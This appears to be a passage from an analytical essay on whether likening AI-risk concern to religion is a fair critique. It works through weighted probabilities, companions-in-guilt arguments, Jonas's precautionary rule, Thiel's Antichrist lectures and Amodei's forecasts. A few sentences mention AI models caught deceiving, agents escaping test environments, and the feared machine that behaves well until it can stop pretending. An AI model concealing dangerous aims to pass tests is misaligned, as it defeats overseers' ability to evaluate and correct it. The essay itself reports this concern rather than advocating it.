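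If resemblance means having gurus, scriptures and sins, AI optimism and the dismissal of AI risk resemble religion as much as concern about AI risk does. But medicine and road safety also pass that test.

This is a serious problem for the cancellation argument, which needs one meaning of "resemblance" that makes both premises true. The rivals resemble religion equally in the loose sense, but that kind of resemblance doesn't count against any of them. Resemblance in a stricter sense may count against some of them, but they no longer share it equally. The conclusion still holds for the loose sense, since the views keep their relative standing if none of them loses anything. But then there was nothing to cancel, and it would have been simpler to tell the critic that the test is useless.

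### Halving the weights

Suppose, though, that resemblance does count and that some of the rival views also resemble religion. As an illustration, consider a reader who gives a 20 percent chance to catastrophe, 30 percent to abundance and 50 percent to AI turning out to be an ordinary technology, and who assumes that no other outcome is possible. She halves the weight of any view she finds religious, then divides each weight by the new total so that they add up to 100 percent again. If she halves only catastrophe, the weights become 10, 30 and 50, which total 90, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 ÷ 90, or about 11 percent.

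| Views that lose half their weight | Catastrophe | Abundance | Ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Catastrophe and abundance | 13% | 20% | 67% |
| All three | 20% | 30% | 50% |

When the critic says only the pessimists resemble religious believers, the optimists gain a little. If a pessimist replies that the optimists are religious too, and the reader agrees, the probability of catastrophe rises from 11 percent to 13. Catastrophe is then two thirds as likely as abundance, as it was at the start, so in one sense the reply has worked. But catastrophe is still well below its original 20 percent, abundance has fallen from 33 percent to 20, and the view that neither side holds has gained. Defenders of Yudkowsky who answer Andreessen by calling him a preacher are mostly helping Sankar, who expects neither outcome. If Brennan is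 right that Andreessen expects something on the scale of the internet, they are helping Andreessen too.

This happens because the critique applies to the transformation premise, which the catastrophe and abundance views share. Much of what sounds religious in either story is the arrival of a being far greater than humans and the end of life as people have known it. In the table, the chance that AI remakes the world at all, which is the sum of catastrophe and abundance, drops from 50 percent to 33 percent when both lose half their weight. So even if fear and hope resemble religion equally, the critique weakens both relative to the view that nothing so dramatic will happen.

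The cancellation argument therefore works only if the ordinary-technology view also loses half its weight, as in the last row. The only religious charge anyone has seriously made against that view is that dismissing AI risk is a form of denial. This charge fits less well than the others, and it applies only to people who dismiss the risk, while others hold the same view for reasons they publish. Suppose a fifth of the reader's confidence in ordinary technology came from people who dismiss the danger without argument, and the rest came from arguments like those of Narayanan and Kapoor. If she halves only the first part, the ordinary-technology view keeps a weight of 45, and her probability of catastrophe ends at about 14 percent, one point higher than if she had not discounted the dismissers.

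An unequal discount can do more for the pessimists than an equal one. The abundance view fits the religious pattern better, so the reader might halve its weight and cut the weight of catastrophe by only a fifth. The weights become 16 for catastrophe, 15 for abundance and 50 for the remaining view. As shares of the new total, catastrophe stays at about 20 percent and abundance falls to about 19 percent. A pessimist who wants to protect her forecast should therefore hope that the optimists look more religious than she does, because equal resemblance is not enough.

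The critique also has the least effect on the people it is mainly aimed at. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds of catastrophe at 99.5 percent. Someone that sure who gave catastrophe half as much weight would still be at 99 percent. The critique moves undecided people much further, though perhaps not far enough to change what they should do. The reader in the table who discounts only catastrophe still gives it 11 percent, which is enough to make her agree with Hubinger. Few people would board an aeroplane with an 11 percent chance of crashing.

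### A claim and its denial

A critic might say that both sides are equally religious and that he believes neither, but whether he can do this depends on what they claim. "AI will make money worthless" and "AI will kill everyone" can both be unlikely, but "AI will cause a catastrophe" and "AI will not cause a catastrophe" cannot, because one of them must be true. Their probabilities add up to 100 percent, so no argument about religion, however even-handed, could lower both. In the table, the chance of no catastrophe is everything outside the catastrophe column. It starts at 80 percent and rises to 89 percent or 87 percent when the chance of catastrophe falls.

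People usually describe the camps by their stories, so it is easy to miss whether both could be wrong. Lewis gives an example of each case. Critics say that capitalists are bad economists because everyone knows why they want capitalism, and they say the same of Communists and Communism. He replies that the doctrines of one or the other may be false, "or both". His example from religion differs because Christianity is either true or false. Victorian clergymen had a motive for promising poor workers a reward in heaven, and modern people have a motive for believing that no punishment awaits them after death. However bad both motives are, exposing them cannot make both answers improbable.

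Both answers to a yes-or-no question can resemble a religion. In the comments under Alexander's essay at Slate Star Codex, a reader said that the social justice movement is specifically Protestant because it treats every good deed as the bare minimum, whereas Catholics believe that people can do more good than God requires. Alexander answered that every moral philosophy has to choose one position or the other, so a critic can always trace it to one of the two churches. The same is true of forecasts about AI. A person who says the world as we know it will soon end sounds like a prophet, and a person who says life will go on as it always has sounds like a believer in an eternal order. One of them is right, so a forecast can sound religious and be correct.

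Even if both sides resemble religion equally, the resemblance can discredit a particular story, such as the one in which people tame a superintelligence and set out for other galaxies. If an old hope explains the story's details better than any evidence does, a reader can doubt those details and assign more probability to other outcomes, which may include other catastrophes. The resemblance can also discredit the people who tell the story. If a juror learns that the witness who saw the accused at home and the witness who saw him in the street are both liars, she goes back to what she would have thought without their testimony.

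Even if both sides resemble religion equally, and the resemblance is a reason to discount both, the critique can still change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader would give catastrophe a 5 percent chance from her own knowledge alone, which is odds of 1 to 19. Worried scientists then multiply her odds by nine, and reassuring ones cut them in half, which leaves her at 4.5 to 19, or about 19 percent. If she decides that both groups would have spoken the same way whatever the facts were, she has to undo both steps and return to 5 percent. Another reader might have reached 40 percent through her own reading and then let reassuring experts bring her down to 19 percent. If she stops trusting experts of every kind, she goes back up to 40. The discount is equal in both cases, but it moves the two readers in opposite directions because they had relied on different experts.

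### Accusing the critic of hypocrisy

People who answer a charge of being religious with "so are you" often aren't trying to cancel the charge. Some are accusing the critic of hypocrisy, a reply known as *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) applies the term to Mrs Bulver's remark about her husband, but she doesn't accuse him of a fault he has found in her. She only attributes his opinion to his being a man. If he had answered that she said so because she was a woman, his reply would have been a tu quoque.

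In another essay in *God in the Dock*, Lewis gives the usual reason why the reply fails. The essay is about a vicar who preaches on the joys of family life and then bullies his children over lunch. The vicar's hypocrisy did not much trouble Lewis, who says that only a fool would ignore a doctor's warning about alcohol because the doctor drinks too much. In the same way, Andreessen can write a creed with patron saints and still be right that some pessimists behave like a cult. His manifesto has no bearing on whether they do, and still less on whether AI is dangerous.

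Hypocrisy does matter when the critic asks people to rely on his judgement. The doctor's warning rests on medical research that anybody can look up, but when Andreessen calls his opponents a cult, he is mostly asking readers to trust his ability to recognise one. He sees nothing odd in his own manifesto, so his judgement on this is not very reliable. Readers have reason to give his opinion less weight and look at the behaviour themselves, but his hypocrisy gives them no reason to think better of the pessimists.

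Lewis's complaint about the vicar is a better model for criticising the critics. He thought the vicar was repeating a sentimental tradition about home life without having looked at his own home. A critic makes the same mistake if he calls people a doomsday cult only because that is the usual label for people who predict disaster. This would be a mistake even if his own writing were sober.

### Arguing that the critique proves too much

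A stronger reply is that the critic's argument would also condemn beliefs that he is sure are sound. Moral philosophers call this a *companions in guilt* argument. The phrase comes from J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that there are no moral facts and advised his opponents to look for other subjects that his reasoning would undermine. Cowie and Rowland give an example in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the strategy. Suppose someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree widely about morality. People also disagree about the age of the earth, which geologists put at about 4.5 billion years and some believers at about 6,000. Nobody concludes that the earth has no particular age, so disagreement alone cannot show that there are no moral facts.

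An argument like this makes two claims. The first, which Cowie and Rowland call the companionship claim, is that the critic's reasoning also applies to the other case. The second, the costliness claim, is that he would then have to give up something he has good reason to keep. According to the survey *Companions in guilt arguments* (2018), people should reject an argument that overreaches in this way.

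The optimists' resemblance to religious believers does little to defend the pessimists, because many critics of the pessimists can easily give up the abundance view too. Andreessen would find that painful, if he means what he says about the philosopher's stone, but Sankar would happily give up both the fear and the promise of paradise, and Torres already has. Cowie and Rowland point out that critics can always reverse this kind of argument. If moral scepticism leads to scepticism about mathematics, one person concludes that moral scepticism must be wrong, and another concludes that mathematics is doubtful too. Both accept that the two subjects are alike, but they differ about which judgement they are more willing to abandon.

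So a defender of the catastrophe view needs a similar case that nearly everybody accepts, such as the chemists who warned about the ozone layer in the 1970s. A few experts predicted a worldwide disaster that nobody could see, blamed it on ordinary comforts like spray cans, and asked all nations to change their ways before it was too late. A critic with a loose template could have called them a doomsday sect, but they were right. Anyone who accepts this has to admit that foreseeing a disaster and calling for repentance are not signs of error. The defender can use this argument against Sankar as well, without mentioning Andreessen or Musk.

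The critic will answer that the chemists had chemistry to support them. Defenders of morality face the same difficulty when they compare it to mathematics. Moral facts and numbers are equally invisible, but scientists cannot explain the world without numbers, and it is much less clear that they need moral facts. Cowie, in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, sees a tension between the two main premises of a popular version of this strategy, which compares moral facts to facts about what people ought to believe. He concludes that the argument must be either unsound or ineffective in debate.

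The ozone comparison has a similar problem, since the evidence that makes the chemists' warning hard to reject may also distinguish them from people who fear superintelligence. But this time the problem is worse for the critic, because by citing the chemists' evidence he concedes that evidence separates good warnings from bad ones and that resemblance to a sect does not. He can still argue that the evidence about AI is poor, and he may be right, but that argument doesn't require comparing AI risk to religion.

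Lillehammer (2019), in *Companions in guilt*, distinguishes arguments of this kind that work by entailment from those that work by analogy. The AI debate contains both. If someone proves that machines cannot exceed human intelligence, the catastrophe and abundance views both fail, because both depend on the transformation premise. This link is close to an entailment, so defenders of either view cannot rescue it by pointing out how the two differ. The link between AI researchers and ozone chemists is only an analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two groups are.

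This use of the symmetry succeeds against critics who rely on the loose template, and it is probably the best short answer to them. But as Cowie and Rowland note of the strategy in general, it shows that something is wrong with the critic's argument without showing which step is wrong or which view is correct. It also does not answer a critic with a narrower complaint. If he has shown that a particular forecaster keeps moving her dates without learning anything, comparing her to the ozone chemists does not defend her, because they didn't do that.

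### Asking for consistency

Some people who raise the symmetry objection ask only that the critic examine his own side with the tools he uses on the other. Bloor's principle expresses this request well. A historian who follows it asks what Galileo and his opponents each saw, whom they wanted to please and what they had learned at school. She does not explain his belief that the moon has mountains by his telescope and their disbelief by prejudice alone. Applied to AI, the principle would require a critic who traces the fear of extinction to a need for meaning to ask what needs the ordinary-technology view meets. That view may, for example, suit a software executive who wants to sell AI to businesses without frightening them. Bloor also requires a theory to apply to itself, so the critic has to account for his own taste for exposing believers.

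*The AI doomers are not making an argument* is a partial example of such treatment, although its title singles out one camp. The journalist, who trained in philosophy, found the case for catastrophe convincing while reading Yudkowsky and Soares and the opposite case convincing while reading their opponents, much as one drawing can look like a rabbit and then a duck, but never both at once. The article concludes that each side offers a worldview, a set of assumptions, evidence, methods of prediction and values that fit together so well that a faulty part is hard to see, and that the remedy is to take both worldviews apart. "Worldview" is a fairer diagnosis than "religion" because it doesn't imply that one of the parts must be blind faith, and because the article also applies it to people who think AI is normal.

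A critic has no good excuse for refusing the demand for consistency, but he can meet it and still conclude that one camp is much more dogmatic than the others. Bloor makes a similar point in Briatte's interview, where he insists that symmetry does not imply equal validity. People who expect a consistent critic to find every camp equally dogmatic are repeating the cancellation argument.

### Doing the sum

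The remaining use of the symmetry is to send people back to the evidence about AI, because accusations of religion settle nothing if everybody can make them against everybody else. Lewis reached the same conclusion. He called Bulverism "a truly democratic game" because anyone can play it all day, and it gives no advantage to people who reason. He warned that when each side uses it against the other, the public ends up distrusting reason itself. In the case of AI, this distrust would favor the optimists, because a government that regards every expert as a believer will probably do nothing, and companies can go on building the technology without public agreement.

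This use succeeds even if the symmetry is inexact, because going back to the evidence would be good advice if only one camp looked religious. But this advice is harder to follow than Lewis's example suggests. A person can check his bank balance in a day, whereas some of the evidence about AI isn't available yet, such as how a machine much cleverer than its makers would behave. The journalist who kept seeing first the rabbit and then the duck usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument, but could not do it here.

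Some of the evidence is still available. Outsiders can find out whether agents have broken out of a test environment and, if so, which safeguards failed. They can also check how many working hours involve AI, which matters to Narayanan and Kapoor, and whether biologists are making major discoveries faster, which matters to Amodei. None of these will settle the question alone, but believers and unbelievers would see the same figures.

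Readers will still rely on other people's judgement for the parts nobody can check yet, so the lender's question about his friend's record becomes relevant again. Following Lewis's order, a reader should still check what she can before she asks why anyone believes the rest. When she does ask, how the forecasters have treated evidence in the past is a much better guide than whether they sound like a church.

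## Whether the critique can fairly single out one camp

A critic can accept that every camp sounds a little religious and still fairly argue that one deserves more doubt than its rivals, if he names a feature other than resemblance to religion that only this camp has. He must look for that feature in every camp, including his own, and judge it by the same standard.

The feature also has to be relevant. It counts against a belief if people with that feature would probably keep the belief even if the facts were against it. For example, someone might trust climate warnings more than AI warnings because climate scientists published projections of warming decades ago that temperature measurements have since shown to be broadly right. That would be a good reason even if the climate scientists sounded more like prophets than the AI researchers did.

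Critics of beliefs about AI can choose from at least five questions: whether outsiders can check the reasoning, whether the belief is comforting, who profits from it, what its holders do when a forecast fails, and whether those holders say their aim is religious.

### Reasoning that outsiders can check

A forecast is easier to trust if other people can test some of the steps behind it without relying on the forecaster. Amodei's argument about biology meets this standard because anyone can count major discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also meets it because surveys can measure how many working hours involve AI.

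The catastrophe view looks worse because good safety test results seem unable to reassure many people who hold it. They fear a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, and such a machine would pass its tests. Barkun described a similar habit in believers who decide that the enemy planted the evidence against their beliefs.

A pessimist can escape this charge only if she lets good results lower her estimate of the risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain model is secretly dangerous. A safe model would always pass a particular test, and a dangerous one would fail it one time in ten. If the model passes, her estimate should fall to about 18 percent, and after ten independent passes it should fall to about 8 percent. She may reply that a really clever machine would never fail. But researchers have already caught some leading models in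 deception, and pessimists cite these cases as evidence for their view, so they must also accept passes as slight evidence against it.

Nobody can yet test what a machine far cleverer than its makers would do. This is also a problem for the optimists, who assume that such a machine would cure diseases when asked.

Some enthusiasts give no argument that can be checked. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, the scholars of religion J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen complain that experts literally invoke magic to describe how AI works, which makes for very good marketing. Scott and Klassen close with a calmer expectation, taken from their colleague Monique Scheer. New technologies have caused panics before, and most turned out to be "neither everything nor nothing, but something in the mundane in-between". This is the ordinary-technology view, and it is a reasonable summary of past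 cases. But it gives no reasoning to check either, and "in-between" covers every outcome except paradise and extinction.

A critic who asks for checkable steps can therefore fault particular arguments in all three camps. The critic can fairly say that the catastrophe view has a weak point where good evidence is hard to find, but not that the other two views have none.

### Comfort and fear

People tend to believe what they want to be true. This is a reason to be more suspicious of the abundance view than of the catastrophe view, since many people want to live to 150 and hardly anyone wants AI to kill them.

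The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose 1979 book supplied much of the theory behind the precautionary principle, thought that fear for the distant future hardly comes naturally to us. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that Jonas contrasted it with the fear of violent death described by Thomas Hobbes, which overcomes people without any effort. Jonas said that we have to teach ourselves to fear for people who live centuries from now, because we will not share their fate.

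If Jonas is right, a longtermist who fears for future generations has not simply given in to an emotion. But he wanted people to be open to fear even of "merely conjectural and distant forecasts", so someone who took his advice would be afraid whether or not the forecast was any good. Her fear would therefore be no evidence about AI, though it would show that she was conscientious. Besides, many people who worry about AI are afraid for themselves and their own children, and that fear needs no training.

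A frightening belief can also reward its holder by giving her a task, and so can a hopeful one. Epstein told Mother Jones (2026) that people in the technology industry find it "incredibly useful" to present their products as the answer to the meaning of life. An engineer who thinks she is ending disease gets a purpose and a happy ending, whereas a campaigner who expects extinction gets a purpose but also lives in dread. So there is somewhat more reason to suspect the engineer of believing what suits her. A person who expects AI to be ordinary gets no great role in history, but she can look forward to a quiet life and enjoy seeing through other people's excitement.

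Public opinion doesn't fit very well with the objection that fear of AI attracts people who like to belong to a small group that knows better. According to Mother Jones, more than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in November 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. But Pew's question wasn't about extinction. Will Manidis, an AI entrepreneur who writes about technology and religion, thinks the average American objects to AI because it wastes water, raises power bills and scams grandparents.

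Comfort therefore gives the critic a modest reason to doubt the optimists more than the pessimists. He would need to know a good deal about a particular person to say more.

### Who profits

People who sell AI have the most money to gain from the abundance view, which is a reason to discount their promises. Becker and Johnson argue that sellers also gain from fear, because frightening stories make a product look powerful. Scott and Klassen make a related point about alignment. They think the idea of a robot god that people can only half control diverts attention from the growing power of corporations, which presumably suits the corporations.

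Manidis wants the industry to prosper, and he seems to think that frightening stories harm it. He complained to Mother Jones about Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably destroy the world but that people would build "great companies" first, asking, "Why would you say that?" If alarm were reliably good advertising, he would have less reason to complain. But this is only one person's opinion, and a remark that puts off the public may still excite investors.

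Outside the companies, politicians can win votes from fear of AI. Politico obtained recordings of lectures that the investor Peter Thiel gave in Nashville in September and October 2026. In them he says that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV use the unpopularity of AI to make themselves more popular, and that the pope wanted to distract people from the church's child abuse scandals. *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI* (2026), from the pro-Leo newsletter Letters from Leo, replies that Leo named AI as a priority two days after his election. This shows that his interest began early, but it doesn't rule out Thiel's explanation, because the scandals began even earlier. Thiel may well be right that some politicians gain from opposing AI. That is a reason to check their claims, but their motives aren't evidence that AI is safe.

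People who expect AI to be ordinary have interests of their own. Sankar works for Palantir, whose government contracts depend on minimal oversight, according to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A forecast of ordinary progress gives governments little reason to increase oversight. Farrell admits in *Programmable Mutter* that he and his co-authors have their "own dog in this fight", because they have developed a rival theory of what AI is. Scott and Klassen argue in their essay's subtitle that critical AI studies needs the study of religion, which is their own subject.

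Since everybody gains something, a critic learns more by asking who has given something up. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic before he accused it of gambling with people's lives. Executives who promise abundance have not had to make such a sacrifice. So self-interest is a fair reason to single out the companies' promises, and perhaps Sankar's reassurances, but hardly the fears of people who left. However, a sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere, and people can be sincere and wrong, as the members of Heaven's Gate were when they gave up their lives.

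### What people do when a forecast fails

The best reason for distrusting the transformation premise used to be its record of failed predictions. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that most people working in AI were disappointed with what they had achieved in the past 25 years, despite the high hopes many had started with. Later waves of enthusiasm also ended in disappointment. A critic in the 1990s could have said with some justification that researchers had repeatedly and wrongly announced the arrival of thinking machines.

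Many forecasters have made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and from people with good forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent results on benchmarks (standard tests of what AI can do) suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. This counts against the view that the technology was sure to stall. It counts less against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main claims are about AI's effects on society, not its test scores. It also gives little support to the catastrophe view, since a machine can improve faster than experts expected and still do as people tell it.

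The institute's finding concerns accuracy, but a critic judging whether people think like believers also needs to know how they respond to their mistakes. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has graded the scenario's early predictions itself. Forecasters who grade their own work may be lenient, and they also choose which predictions to grade. But the predictions and grades are public, so a hostile reader can check them. Believers who reinterpret a failed prophecy do not usually invite this. The scenario's decisive events are due in 2027 and later, so nobody can yet say whether the group will treat a failed prediction of catastrophe as frankly as a failed prediction about a benchmark.

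Altman's promise was easier to keep. In 2025 he expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations is the obvious candidate for such an insight. The company announced that one of its models had found a case in which the solution becomes infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The day before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result on related equations, reached with Levent Alpöge, and had accused OpenAI of serious misconduct. Even if OpenAI deserves full credit, the result confirms only one step towards abundance. Altman's more distinctive forecasts, such as the one about capable robots, are not due until 2027.

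Some people on the other side expected the same news. The mathematician Nestor Guillen wrote most of his essay in August and showed it to friends before either announcement. In it, he imagined a language model settling a famous problem about fluids and explained why this would be a triumph for the human mathematicians whose work it used. Farrell calls the essay "sort-of" pre-registered, a term for studies in which scientists state in advance what they expect to find. Aaronson took the same event as proof that the machine god was coming. An event that both theories lead people to expect cannot help anyone choose between them.

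Other predictions that can be checked as of late 2026 also mostly concern how capable AI would become, which the catastrophe and abundance views agree about. The two views differ on forecasts that can't be checked yet, such as extinction or the end of money, and no one would be left to confirm an extinction forecast that came true.

Warnings raise another difficulty because people give them hoping to be wrong. Jonas wrote that it would be "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists later because things "did not turn out so bad after all", as Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him. A fair record would therefore treat each warning as a claim that something will happen unless people take a certain action, and note whether they took it. Forecasters could abuse this rule by taking credit for every disaster that didn't happen. But AI pessimists have little room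 to do so, because governments have not agreed to stop AI development. A pessimist whose predicted year of catastrophe has passed can't claim that a treaty prevented it.

A critic who compares records can fairly distrust individuals, such as a forecaster who changes her predicted date without saying what she learned, or a sceptic who is sure that AI has peaked every time a new model disappoints him. But he doesn't yet have the records to show that one camp does this more than the others.

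### Saying that the aim is religious

Levandowski made his wish for a god explicit by filing papers to found a church. Bianchi, in *Vibe-coding Religion*, calls him "the honest one" among people who already believed much the same thing.

In 2026, a critic could find many openly religious aims among supporters of technology. Mother Jones describes a group of Christian investors, whom the magazine opposes, who argue that progress is a moral good and that Christians have a duty to embrace it. The group includes Trae Stephens, of the defence company Anduril, and Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. So Andreessen accuses the pessimists of running an apocalypse cult while a partner at his own firm promotes technology in Christian terms.

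Some Christians also oppose AI in Christian terms. The British writer Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental activist who became an Orthodox Christian, argues in *Against the Machine* (2025) that technology is almost a living being with an anti-Christian agenda. Like Yudkowsky, he fears that machines may end human life as we know it, but for very different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for laws and treaties, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask for audits and monitoring.

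An open religious aim is easy to find, but it is a poor guide to who deserves doubt. A critic who marks Boyle down for her faith and lets off a colleague who shares it but keeps quiet is penalising candour. Religious people can also give reasons that an unbeliever can assess, as Leo does when he asks governments to keep weapons under human control. Lewis, who objected strongly to Bulverism, was famous for defending Christianity by argument. The critic can use an open religious aim to work out which premises to look for, but he still has to find out whether the person's conclusion depends on them.

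### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

Even if the critic finds no feature that separates the fearful from the hopeful, Jonas offered a possible reason to listen to the fearful first. He thought that our power to change the world was growing while our ability to foresee the results was shrinking. When people cannot predict well and humanity itself may be at stake, he argued, they should adopt a "pragmatic rule to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He justified the rule with the moral axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

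Jonas conceded that the ecological forecasts of his day were uncertain, but he thought his rule didn't depend on them. He did not claim that prophets of doom are more often right. In his view, we learn what we value when we imagine losing it, and the loss only has to be possible. His rule is therefore advice about what to do, not a prediction. *The Imperative of Responsibility* also grounds the rule in metaphysics instead of religion, so a critic cannot simply dismiss it as a sermon.

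For this reason, Jonas's rule and the resemblance critique can both be sound. If a reader lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 11 because the pessimists sound like a sect, Jonas's advice would be the same. But a pessimist who quotes Jonas against Andreessen doesn't answer Andreessen's objection that her forecast isn't credible. She only gives a reason to act on the forecast even if it is improbable.

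The word "essence" in the axiom matters for the abundance view because Jonas also objected to utopia. He criticised the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who hoped that technology would remove all drudgery and make people's work the same as their hobbies. Jonas thought that people in such a world would lose their spontaneity, because the hobby would become a duty; their freedom, because the state would have to supervise it; and their dignity, because they would know that nothing they did mattered. Amodei, who expects the present economic system to stop making sense, faces a version of this worry even if all his forecasts come true.

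The usual reply to Jonas is that caution can do harm too. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose safe superintelligence would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, so that each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent every death, the figure rises to 0.75 points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than ten percent could easily think that a year of careful work would lower the risk that much. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion could not, because there is not that much risk to remove.

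Jonas would refuse to make this calculation, since his axiom forbids the gamble whatever the benefit. But delay can also be a gamble. If careful countries stopped work on AI and a careless one continued, extinction might become more likely. Delay might also leave people without a medicine they needed against a future plague. His axiom would then count against both stopping and continuing, so he would have to compare the probabilities after all.

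The rule also doesn't help when two prophets foretell different dooms. Jonas discussed whether a well-meaning tyranny might be necessary to save the environment, and whether its rulers might have to use what Plato called a noble lie. Some readers have accused him of authoritarianism. Dinneen defends him by arguing that these passages are meant to frighten people into changing their ways while they still have a choice. That reading is plausible, but many people would count a worldwide tyranny as a doom too.

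### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir who describes himself as a Protestant (National Catholic Reporter, 2026), has been warning of this second doom. He has lectured on the Antichrist in San Francisco, Rome and Nashville and has written two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe. The first, *Voyages to the End of the World* in First Things, introduces a debate among writers over whether science will "summon or suppress the Antichrist". The second, according to Lichtenberg, describes the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination and uses fear of climate change, AI and nuclear war to gain power over everybody.

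Thiel calls Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. He thinks they unknowingly serve the Antichrist by asking for the treaties and moratoriums that a world ruler would need. He takes the Antichrist's slogan, "Peace and safety", from St Paul's warning that sudden destruction will come when people say those words.

His complaint differs from Andreessen's. He holds beliefs about the end of the world himself, so he can't object to other people for holding them. He objects that they resemble the Antichrist's helpers. This is still an argument from resemblance, and it can't show that Yudkowsky is mistaken about AI, because the Antichrist's helpers might be right about the danger and wrong about the remedy.

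Thiel has a serious political argument that doesn't depend on his theology, which is that any authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere could also oppress people everywhere. International inspectors have monitored nuclear plants for decades without becoming a world government, which is somewhat reassuring, though enforcing a ban on AI might require closer surveillance. Thiel describes the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?", according to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*. He is right that both are possible, but so are other outcomes, such as a weak treaty or one that lapses after ten years.

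He deserves some credit for consistency. He hopes that a *katechon*, the biblical power that restrains the Antichrist, will hold the danger back, but he concedes that anything strong enough to do this might itself become the Antichrist. He says America is the natural candidate for both roles. The UnPopulist objects that he never applies this thought to himself, although the AI technology he backs can serve a powerful state very well.

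Thiel is less consistent about who fits the description. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Spooky Halloween With Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* (2026), which summarises a friendly account of the Nashville lectures, he says the Antichrist should be young (ideally 33), popular, probably a politician, and obsessed with the coming apocalypse. But RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026) reports that he has suggested the late Pope Francis, who became pope at 76, could have been the Antichrist. Thiel himself has lectured on the apocalypse for years, so he meets the last criterion. He has joked that he may lack the self-knowledge to see that he is the Antichrist, but says he doesn't meet the criteria. It is fair to say that he fails most of them, but so does Yudkowsky, who is neither young nor a politician.

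Lichtenberg makes the strongest use of the profit test against Thiel. Thiel has argued against regulation on political and economic grounds for 30 years, and his Antichrist resembles everyone who might constrain his investments. Lichtenberg does not accuse him of insincerity and accepts that he takes his sources seriously. But Thiel reached his conclusion decades before he found the theological argument for it, and he would probably still believe it without that argument. Other people therefore have no reason to treat the theology as new support for his politics.

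Lichtenberg also complains that Thiel closes the debate. Nobody can calmly discuss the details of an AI law with a man who thinks it prepares the way for ultimate evil. And since Thiel says that the legionnaires don't know whom they serve, they can't clear themselves by being honest or well-meaning. Accusations of denial have the same problem. David Gibson of Fordham University, as reported by RELEVANT, finds in the lectures "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview". He may be right, but plenty of evangelicals listen to the other side when they discuss regulation, so the fault is in how Thiel argues.

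### Manidis and the missing apologetic

Manidis is also a Christian, but he asks for the opposite of what Thiel does. In an essay that went viral in January 2026, he blamed Boston's decline as a centre of technology on taxes and regulation. He saw an underlying cause in the city's elite, who increasingly felt that rapid technological change was unsettling and perhaps dangerous. He warned that the whole industry would decline too if its leaders could not explain why innovation is a "moral imperative". He told Mother Jones that they had failed to communicate "a coherent apologetic".

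An apologetic is a reasoned defence of a faith, addressed to people who do not share it. A critic could quote Manidis's use of the word as an admission, and would have a better case than with most of Andreessen's religious vocabulary, because Manidis chose it with its meaning in mind. But the word describes giving reasons to unbelievers, which critics accuse religious people of avoiding. Thiel and Manidis are both open about their faith, but they treat opponents very differently. A critic who judged them only by their open religious aims would have to treat them alike.

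The weakness in Manidis's request is that he already believes innovation is a moral imperative and wants someone to find arguments for it. People who work this way may find good arguments, as defence lawyers often do, but they would have looked for them whether or not the conclusion was true. A campaign group that hires writers to make the case for a pause in AI development has the same problem. In both cases a reader should ignore the enthusiasm and examine the arguments.

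If public unease ruined Boston's technology industry, cities with similar taxes and rules but more cheerful elites should have done better. Economists could check this. If they found no such cities, his view of Boston would lose some support, and it would be worth seeing whether he changed his mind. Even if he were right about Boston, he would still have to show that innovation is morally good, which depends on what people invent. Mother Jones reports that he lists online gambling, and sexual content that reaches children, among the things Americans associate with AI. A defender of innovation in general would have to defend these too, or explain which innovations he means.

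### Amodei's two forecasts

Amodei is a difficult case for a critique that singles out one camp, because he belongs to both. He expects AI to cure most diseases and also thinks it may bring disaster. A critic who calls fear of AI a cult and hope for it common sense would have to accept the first view and dismiss the second as religious. Yet both views start from the premise that there could be millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Those copies could speed up biology, but they would also be very hard to stop if they went wrong or if a dictator owned them.

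Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes AI's potential benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* and also warns of its dangers. Neither wishful thinking nor a taste for dread explains why he does both. Profit explains it better, since Anthropic can use the promise to attract investors and the warning to present itself as the responsible company. Readers should therefore discount both when they come from him, but not completely, because people who own no shares in Anthropic make the same arguments.

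Amodei's dates are harder to judge. Between his two essays, his earliest date for powerful AI moved from 2026 to about 2027. A hostile critic would say that the date has slipped, as dates for the end of the world usually do. Amodei can fairly answer that he gave 2026 only as the earliest possibility, but delay can't prove a forecast wrong if it has no latest date. If he gave a probability for each year, readers could score his forecasts and see whether he lowered his confidence when a year passed without powerful AI or just moved the same probabilities to later years.

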